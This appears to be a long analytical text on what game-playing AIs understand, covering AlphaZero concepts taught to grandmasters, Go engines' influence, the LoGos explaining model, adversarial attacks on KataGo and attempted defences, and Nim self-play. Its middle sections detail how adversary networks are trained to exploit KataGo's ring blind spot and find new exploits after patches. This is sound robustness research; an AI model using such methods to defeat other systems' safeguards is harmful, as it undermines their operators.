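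The larger problem is the lack of a control group. All four grandmasters studied concept puzzles, so nobody knows how much they would have improved after studying the same number of unrelated AlphaZero positions. They may simply have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet, odd one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such ideas routinely. Even so, the players had to learn what kind of answer was expected, and a champion who initially scored 0 out of 12 could have improved a lot by learning that. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The researchers assigned them to the two tests at random, but with only four per concept in each test, one set could well have been easier.

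The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Their experiment with the student network included a comparison with random positions, but their experiment with people did not.

### What Go players learned from engines

Professional Go offers far more data, but not from an experiment. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chances it loses compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became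 available in 2017.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence found in no earlier game in the database. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

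The players seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions, rather than just memorising engine moves as Hills's rote learner memorises an explanation. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

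KataGo may overrate people who train with similar engines, since they may pick up its preferences, including any bad ones. But it is so much stronger than they are that most of its preferences are probably worth copying. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or accompanied it.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how entangled positions became in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treat each position as a network of groups and contested areas. To measure the links, they add a stone at a random empty point, see how KataGo's forecast of who will own each point changes, and repeat this many times. Groups and areas whose forecasts change together have strong links. They define "tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If four groups are linked in two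 separate pairs, each with strength 1, the tension is 1. If all four are linked to one another at that strength, the tension is 3, since a move that affects one group now affects them all.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. It is now close to that of Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine. The timing only partly fits AlphaGo's influence, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, when much weaker search programs were appearing.

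High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since random moves produce more of it than professional play does, and beginners produce more than masters. Professionals now play more complicated positions than their predecessors did, but their error rates still rise through the late middle game as fights accumulate. The evidence only partly supports the title's claim that professionals have learned to handle such positions.

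### Does a good teacher have to understand?

One could argue that a concept must be real if an agent can teach it to another. If a concept vector reflected only chance features of a few positions, studying its prototypes would not help with new positions. This argument is fairly convincing for the student network. The prototypes seem to share something that guides AlphaZero's play and that another network can learn.

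An agent may not understand anything even if people learn from it. People could learn in much the same way from an endgame tablebase, which contains only positions and results. A strong player who studied its perfect lines might notice a pattern that nobody had described and use it in her own games, but she would have supplied the understanding herself.

The grandmasters did something similar, working only from moves and never seeing a concept vector. One gave their own reasons for a quiet queen move in another puzzle, explaining that it stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects f4. Schut and colleagues wrote the description of the concept behind that puzzle, and they admit it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

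AlphaZero still contributes something that a tablebase doesn't, because the researchers used its activations to decide which puzzles belong together. If these groups teach people more than random groups of equally difficult puzzles, the grouping contains useful information from AlphaZero. The student network provides some evidence for this, but the grandmasters' scores can't, because no grandmaster studied the random groups.

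### A program that gives reasons

A language model can write explanations of its moves, so a person doesn't have to supply them. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model, to play Go and explain its moves. They called the resulting model LoGos. They first trained it on 10 million positions with KataGo's analysis written out in a fixed template, 100,000 human commentaries, and examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate estimates of the chance of winning and moves that KataGo ranked highly. The reward did not depend on whether the explanation was correct.

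In 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time. A version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals did so 87.8% of the time, and one that imitates beginners did so 67.4% of the time. The beginner score shows that the standard is lenient, but LoGos is clearly a strong player.

Ma and colleagues recruited more than twenty amateur players to assess the explanations. The players saw a position and the model's response, then marked the move correct or incorrect and the explanation correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

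| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

Evaluators accepted 96.5% of LoGos's moves but only 55.6% of its explanations, according to the paper (the counts in its table give 55.3%). LoGos gave an incorrect explanation for 37 correct moves, so it can evidently find a good move without being able to explain why it is good.

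Some of these errors may only be wrong vocabulary. Go has more than 600 specialised terms, and LoGos once called D17 a "star point", the name for certain marked intersections, when the star point is next to it at D16. A player could make that mistake and still know why D17 is the right move. Many of the ambiguous explanations were too vague to be wrong, such as the claim that a move establishes "a solid base". The amateur raters may also have missed mistakes in the play of a program stronger than they are.

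LoGos may not have chosen a move for the reason it gives, even if its explanation of the move is correct. The raters compared its text with the position, not with the computation that produced the move. One response includes the stage direction "Rolling a black stone between fingers", which LoGos can't do, so at least some of the text imitates a commentator rather than reporting how the model chose.

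LoGos gave a more informative explanation in one game that it lost. It wrote that it needed to respond to Black's move at H8, and it played nearby when the best move was at H16. It made the same kind of mistake in another position. Ma and colleagues attribute such errors to the difficulty of working out the board from a long list of moves, and LoGos did much better late in the game when they gave it the board directly. The stated reason was bad Go, but an opponent who read it could predict that LoGos would answer locally again.

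## How do weak players beat superhuman Go engines?

An opponent can beat a Go engine without playing well if it can predict the engine's mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a program that does this and wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though a novice can beat the program.

### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues call their program an adversary, because they trained it to beat one opponent rather than to play well in general, and they call that opponent, KataGo, the victim. They used the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time and kept its weights fixed. The adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone can with a public engine, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

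The adversary was trained much like AlphaZero. The main changes included having it play KataGo instead of copies of itself, and having it learn only from the positions in which it had to move, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also draws the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy head, whereas an ordinary search picks them the way it picks the program's own moves. Suppose a move sets a trap that loses to one correct reply and wins against every other. An ordinary search soon finds the correct reply, and the trap's value falls towards −1. If KataGo's policy head gives that reply a probability of 5%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and the adversary is likely to set it.

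This picture of KataGo is slightly wrong, because KataGo normally searches before it moves. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. This did not improve the finished adversary's results in tests against KataGo with up to 128 visits.

The third change was to train the adversary against gradually stronger opponents, because a network with random weights would lose nearly every game against a strong KataGo and learn little about winning. The adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to the next version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network without search, the researchers raised KataGo's visits in stages from 2 to 131,072 and required a 75% win rate at each stage.

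The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which loses under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the next adversary they trained found the attack described below.

Training this second adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, about 14% as much as KataGo, which took at least 15,881. The adversary played about a million training games to KataGo's 57 million, but many of them took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network is also much smaller, with 6 blocks to KataGo's 40.

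### How often it wins

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all these matches. KataGo could pass freely, but the adversary no longer relied on it passing. With the block on passing in place, the adversary still won 95.7% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
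| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Every row but the first has far more visits than the 128 that make KataGo superhuman. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The last figure is less certain than the others. It comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also had to run 1,024 parts of KataGo's search at the same time, which tends to make a given number of visits less effective. But KataGo should win practically every game against an opponent this weak, so even 58% would be remarkable.

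The games are rarely close. The project's web page *Cyclic attack* shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to capture one very large group, so the result depends almost entirely on that capture.

### The ring

The adversary first places a small group where KataGo can surround it. The group has too little room to make two eyes, so a human player would normally call it dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside.

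The ring now has enemy stones on both sides. If it can't make two eyes, it has to capture some of those stones or connect to a safe group. Otherwise the adversary can fill its liberties and capture the whole ring. KataGo usually has many chances to save it, but rates it as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late.

Suppose KataGo's ring and the white group surrounding it have five liberties each, with no eyes and no shared liberties. If KataGo starts filling White's liberties now, it will capture one move before White can. If it plays even one move elsewhere, White will capture first. But if KataGo's network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, the ring will seem to have ten, and KataGo will seem to have time for five moves elsewhere.

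Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, analysed a typical game on the web page *Game analysis*. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits a move. By move 9, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%, which was reasonable because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20, the adversary began building the small inner group. Elsewhere, the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves in the centre, because it was already strong there.

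The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. After move 189, the ring was lost. The game lasted another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In most games that KataGo loses to the adversary, its estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game at 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It then fell below 1%, returned to 99% and fell below 1% again by move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

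### Why more search helps only partly

Search helps less here than it did in Leela's forgotten puzzles. KataGo's value head often remains wrong until just before the capture, so the search has to look much further ahead to find a reliable evaluation.

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then reran KataGo's search on these positions with more visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

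However, these games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version trained against far deeper search and sets traps that take longer to close. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 of the earlier version's wins, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 of the final version's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

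### A beginner's strength and a learnable plan

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS. After more than 2,300 games, KGS ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary because its search assumed that human opponents would reply as KataGo would. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

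One of those versions was an early, much weaker network. Partway through training, the adversary was winning more and more games against the strong networks but fewer against this one. The researchers suggest that the weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group under attack. It did not seem to judge the danger any better than the strong networks did.

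Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without any help from a computer. The web page *Human games* lists his results:

- He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, with each using 100,000 visits a move.
- He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.
- He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a customised KataGo. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere.
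- He beat the same program after giving it nine handicap stones, or free moves at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

In his game against KataGo, he had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Since completing the ring was the best move available, KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to defend the ring.

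Pelrine's wins show that the attack is a general plan that a person can understand and adapt, rather than a memorised sequence of moves. He is much stronger than the adversary, so his wins aren't evidence that a beginner could do the same. He also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

He needed a computer to discover the weakness, and players had used KataGo for years without finding a way to exploit it. But chess and Go professionals also use engines to prepare for human opponents, and we still credit them with the wins. A better objection to his wins is that KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats. Its network was frozen, so it had the same weakness in its fifteenth game as in its first, whereas a professional who lost one large ring would check the next one more carefully. Even so, a professional would be unlikely to lose even the first ring, because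 the moves that save it are easy for people to find.

### Other engines

Wang and colleagues tried the adversary on two other superhuman engines without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such engines. The adversary also still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

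People have had more success with the attack. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that Go enthusiasts have used it against engines including Sai and Fine Art. They add that, at about the same time, a DeepMind team found a different way to beat AlphaZero, winning 90% of games against it without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues take the two results as strong evidence that AlphaZero's method is inherently vulnerable. The DeepMind result is weaker evidence about superhuman play, because AlphaZero may not be superhuman at 800 visits.

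### What changes inside KataGo

To test whether the ring itself causes the error, the researchers made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The difference didn't change the best moves or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by at most one point. In two of the three pairs, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

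This is close to the irrelevant-stone test suggested by Hills's account of understanding, and KataGo's network fails it when the rings are large. The network ran without search here, so the failure lies in the network itself.

The researchers also compared the network's activations for the two positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed less when the ring was safe anyway, and showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions. These channels also stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions.

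These channels are evidently linked to the error, but they may not cause it. Differences between the original and later networks became pronounced around layer 21, so the misjudgement may begin before layer 26. The researchers did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed, which would have tested causation more directly.

### Possible causes

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network has learned a method of counting that works only when a group has ends. In a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, he compares it to walking along a group in every direction and adding up liberties or eyes until there are no more stones, which never happens if the group forms a ring.

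Suppose we divide a group into four sections with one, zero, two and one liberties. A running count from section to section goes 1, 1, 3, 4 and stops at the correct total. If the last section connects back to the first, the count continues 5, 5, 7, 8, and after two laps the group appears to have twice as many liberties as it does. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause this error. Wu believes this is because the network can recognise them by other means.

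Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Large rings are rare, and many are safe for other reasons, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. He had found similar errors in ELF and Leela Zero a few years before the attack, but nobody knew that an opponent could reliably produce the positions that cause them.

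His explanation fits the paired positions well, since breaking the ring would give the count a place to stop. But it doesn't explain why KataGo's forecast often stays high until the ring is one move from capture, even though its input marks stones that are low on liberties. The network seems to misjudge the ring even when its input contains the correct count. Nobody has yet traced the counting method in KataGo's activations.

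Another possible cause is the type of network. KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, was convolutional. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross a large ring. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, attribute the weakness to this local processing. They built a network that adds transformer blocks, which let distant points exchange information directly, to the convolutional ones. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, their measure of the attack's chance of success was 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. But both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play, and results on existing games can't show how well the mixed network would resist an adversary trained to beat it.

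Convolution can't be the only cause. According to the web page *Vision transformer*, the research team trained an engine through self-play with a transformer instead of a convolutional network, and the original attack still worked on it. This makes self-play a more likely cause. An engine that plays only itself trains on the positions its own style produces, and neither side deliberately builds a ring of stones that will be captured. The rarity of such positions may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found new cyclic attacks that still beat KataGo after its developer had added some of these positions to its training games.

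## Can the Go weakness be trained away, and what does it show?

Anyone who has lost to the ring attack can learn in a minute to defend against it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. If KataGo could learn this from examples, its weakness would look like a simple gap in its training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports tests of three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Tseng and colleagues judged each defence by training new adversaries against the defended engine, because an engine that beats one fixed attack may still lose to a slightly different one.

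### Training on attack positions

KataGo's public training run had already adopted the simplest defence in December 2022, when it began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. Go players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and adding positions with these rings raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning after several hundred million training steps.

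Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received a year of this training. One adversary, which started from an earlier ring adversary, won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that the training had left fewer shapes that worked, so it had probably removed part of the weakness.

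To find a different weakness, they started another adversary from a version that had not yet discovered the ring. It won 91% of its games against the same network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which this network is superhuman. Its attack, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, needs no ring. It relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo offers the adversary two stones and then needs to capture one stone in return, an exchange that would gain it nothing even without superko. Superko forbids that capture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

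Wu suggested an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a web forum summary of the research. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where they are harmless because the moves came in a different order. He found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the superko rule applies, although its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe without learning the rare exception. The error is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring error.

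In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. The researchers then retrained an older ring adversary against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. This retraining took 293 V100 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo's network. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

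### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions may cover too few kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo and its adversary in alternation, starting from the undefended KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

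After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games when it searched. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

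The defence helped somewhat. The researchers trained another adversary against the final network without letting it practise on any of the intermediate networks. This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring that contains bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It works like a bridge in Hex, because if the opponent takes one of the points, the defender takes the other. After surrounding the ring, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left exposed. Connecting is normally sound, so the network seems to be applying a good habit in a position where it fails.

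Over the nine rounds, training the attacks took 5,114 days of computing on a V100 GPU, while training the defences took only 282. The researchers did not have enough computing power for many more rounds, and they think that producing varied attacks with less computing might lead to a better defence. The training also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from, though still clearly superhuman.

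### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play to test whether the ring error came from convolution. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days. They estimated the transformer's rating as 3,974 at 65,536 visits, slightly above the highest human rating on record. A version with somewhat weaker settings won two of three games against professionals and lost the third largely because of a weakness that early versions of KataGo also had.

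The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 V100 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The transformer is also vulnerable on smaller boards, where its 16 layers should have less trouble taking in the whole board. The retrained adversary beat it on a 13 by 13 board, and the researchers built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that it misjudged. These results are evidence against the explanation that the network is too shallow, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

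As the transformer trained, it became stronger at Go but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. The same happened to a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison. Ordinary self-play therefore seems to worsen the weakness, perhaps by teaching habits that the attack exploits. Another possible explanation is that weaker networks survive the attack by making defensive moves that stronger ones would skip.

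The table compares the new attacks. It lists the compute used to train each one as a share of the compute used to train the defended engine, including the compute for the earlier adversaries each attack started from.

| Defended engine | New attack | Attack's win rate (engine's visits) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
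| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary's ring | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last figure is high mainly because the transformer had so little training. The extra training needed to attack it took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer itself.

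### KataGo's robustness in 2026

In August 2026, the Go teacher Nate Morse told the games blogger Frank Lantz that the ring attack no longer works on KataGo because its developers have trained it on the positions it used to misjudge. Morse thinks KataGo has many other weaknesses, but that most are harder for people to understand. In July, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, had beaten KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Morse said the ring attack played no part in Shin's wins.

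Published results support some of this. Training on an attack does stop that attack, as the fall from 65% to 3% shows. Morse also says that any exploit would be short-lived, because KataGo can train on it. That was true of each particular ring, but up to May 2024, every round of repairs left other rings that a retrained adversary could find.

Published tests seem to stop with the May 2024 network, and KataGo has changed a good deal since then. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained networks, work on blind spots and particular misjudgements continued through 2025. The page also describes Go networks, especially those with few layers, as unusually weak in fights between very large groups. KataGo's May 2026 release notes list experimental support for training transformers but mention no work on attack positions.

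KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, claims that these networks misread complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary analysis, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to ring attacks. The current KataGo may well be much harder to beat this way, but someone would have to train a new adversary against it to find out, because the old attacks test only whether the old repairs still work.

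### Does KataGo understand capture?

A 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gives the case against KataGo. Its author had been certain that any strong engine would learn what liberties and living groups are, because Go has so few basic concepts. The attack suggested that KataGo had instead learned approximations of these concepts that worked well enough in training. The post leaves open whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or has so many errors that a new exploit will always turn up.

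Tseng and colleagues' results fall somewhere in between. All their attacks that still worked against 65,536 visits used rings, so the most serious errors they found belong to one class. But that class has many members. Wu points out that ring fights differ in the size of the ring, the size of any eye it has, whether the group inside is alive, and whether the ring is racing to capture a group outside it. He says self-play explores ordinary fights well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

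This poor carry-over is good evidence that KataGo lacks what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding. The rule for counting liberties is the same for every shape of group. A player who grasped that rule might still misread a difficult ring fight, but wouldn't need separate lessons for each shape of group inside the ring.

The rarity of large rings explains KataGo's original failure fairly well. Wu says that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play, and that it usually makes the Go news. Rarity explains the failures after nine rounds less well, because by then KataGo had played nearly a fifth of its recent training games against opponents that attack rings.

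Those games may still have lacked variety. Once an adversary can win with one kind of ring, its training gives no extra reward for finding another, so KataGo may have trained on many rings of only a few kinds. It would be more informative to train KataGo on a wide range of rings and then test it on kinds left out of training.

Despite its failure with rings, KataGo judges the same fight correctly in many positions once the ring has a gap, and it would be strange to call this guesswork. But the rule of capture applies to rings too, so a network that handles groups correctly only when they don't form a ring has learned something narrower than the rule.

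In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu calls strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Gleave prefers "typically superhuman". Morse believes a perfect player who didn't know KataGo's weaknesses would beat it by less than about 14 points, but the original adversary, which plays at a novice's level, often beat it by several times that margin. A player's average error is therefore very weak evidence of whether it has a blind spot.

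### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that people often overlook this distinction when they compare humans with machines. A machine may fail a test because of a limit that has little to do with its competence, and a person under the same limit might fail too. He recommends testing both under similar constraints before interpreting their mistakes.

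In 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Nobody concluded that he didn't understand checkmate. He had a lapse of attention and would have seen the same mate at once in almost any other game.

The most obvious constraint on KataGo is search. If its network has learned enough to save a ring but the search is too short, more visits should help. Against the ring with bamboo joints, eight times as many visits cut the adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. But that may not show hidden competence in the network, because the search applies the rules exactly and can find a capture that the network misses.

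More visits help much less against the larger-ring attack, which still won most of its games when KataGo used about a thousand times as many visits as it needs to be superhuman. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed more extra search to overcome their strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself whose search was not increased, even though the copy is a far better player than those adversaries.

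The number of layers is another possible limit, but KataGo can judge a broken ring of about the same length, and the transformer failed on a small board. Neither limit explains the failure well, so KataGo probably has a narrow gap in its competence.

Some people compare the ring error to an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who knows the trick. But that person can measure the lines with a ruler, which the illusion doesn't affect. KataGo checks its initial evaluation by searching, but the search relies on the same network, so it often repeats the error.

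### Would an equal search for human blind spots be fair?

The adversary played a frozen opponent and could consult that opponent's network about any position. Nobody has these advantages against a human player. A commenter on the 2023 forum post imagines an attacker who could consult a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times in the same way. Such an attacker would probably find positions that he reliably misplays. Morse similarly says that anyone who hunted for mistakes in Shin's play would find some, but thinks doing so would be pointless and rather rude.

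The existence of a winning attack is weak evidence against understanding, because any imperfect player can be beaten by some line of play. The kind of mistake the player makes is more informative. Tseng and colleagues call an engine "human-robust" if even an all-knowing observer could find no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over, without hindsight, and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended engines meets this standard, since an amateur could almost always make the moves that would save the games it loses.

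The observer's request is itself a hint, because anyone asked to take over will suspect that something is wrong. For much the same reason, a move is easier to find in a chess puzzle than during a game. Asking the person to take over at harmless moments as well would remove the hint. The hint probably matters little for rings, where the saving move is simple, but it could matter a great deal in a test of professionals, whose worst mistakes may also be obvious to an amateur who knows where to look.

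Researchers can't play a million games against a human champion whose play stays fixed, but a network that imitates people might be a partial substitute. In 2024, the KataGo project released a network that predicts the moves of human players of every rank. Researchers could train an adversary against this network and then try its attacks on people of the rank it imitates. An attack that failed on people would have exposed a flaw in the imitation. If people kept losing to the same attack after several defeats, they would have a blind spot much like KataGo's.

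Even then, the comparison would not be quite equal, because someone can tell a person to capture the group inside the ring, while KataGo has to learn the principle from examples. Giving people only the lost games to study, with no explanation, would make the comparison fairer.

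## Does self-play find the exact rule when a game has one?

A match shows which of two players is stronger, but not how far either is from correct play. In a few games and endings, researchers know the correct moves and can count how often an agent finds them. Nim is the simplest case, because one short rule gives the correct move in every position.

### The winning rule in Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

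To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above another, then puts a 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the other columns. This operation is exclusive-or, and its result is the nim-sum.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum isn't zero, by leaving a nim-sum of zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, she has to flip one digit in the twos column and leave the other columns alone. That would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 6, or 5 into 7. Players can't add counters, so the only winning move reduces 3 to 1.

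Her opponent then has to change one heap, which makes at least one column odd again. She can always bring the nim-sum back to zero by changing a heap that has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so if she does this every turn, she takes the last counter.

Whether a number is odd or even is its parity. The Nim rule is a parity check on each column.

### AlphaZero-style training on Nim

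Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents through self-play on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board starts with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards add heaps of 11 and then 13. The agents used 50 to 100 visits a move. Their recurrent network read the board piece by piece, updating a memory as it went.

The agents got better at beating their own earlier versions, though the seven-heap agent stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis also checked the value head against the nim-sum, using every position on the five-heap board and 10,000 random positions on each larger board. The last column of the table shows how a program would score if it called every position a win for the player to move and all positions counted equally. That column is not from their paper.

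| Heaps | Possible positions | Value head's accuracy | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis describe the seven-heap result as no better than random guessing, which is true if guessing means tossing a coin. But most Nim positions are wins. On the five-heap board, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth heap makes the nim-sum zero, whatever the sizes of the first four. Always answering "win" would therefore be right for 90% of positions, so the value head's 90% accuracy on that board is weak evidence that it had learned anything about the rule.

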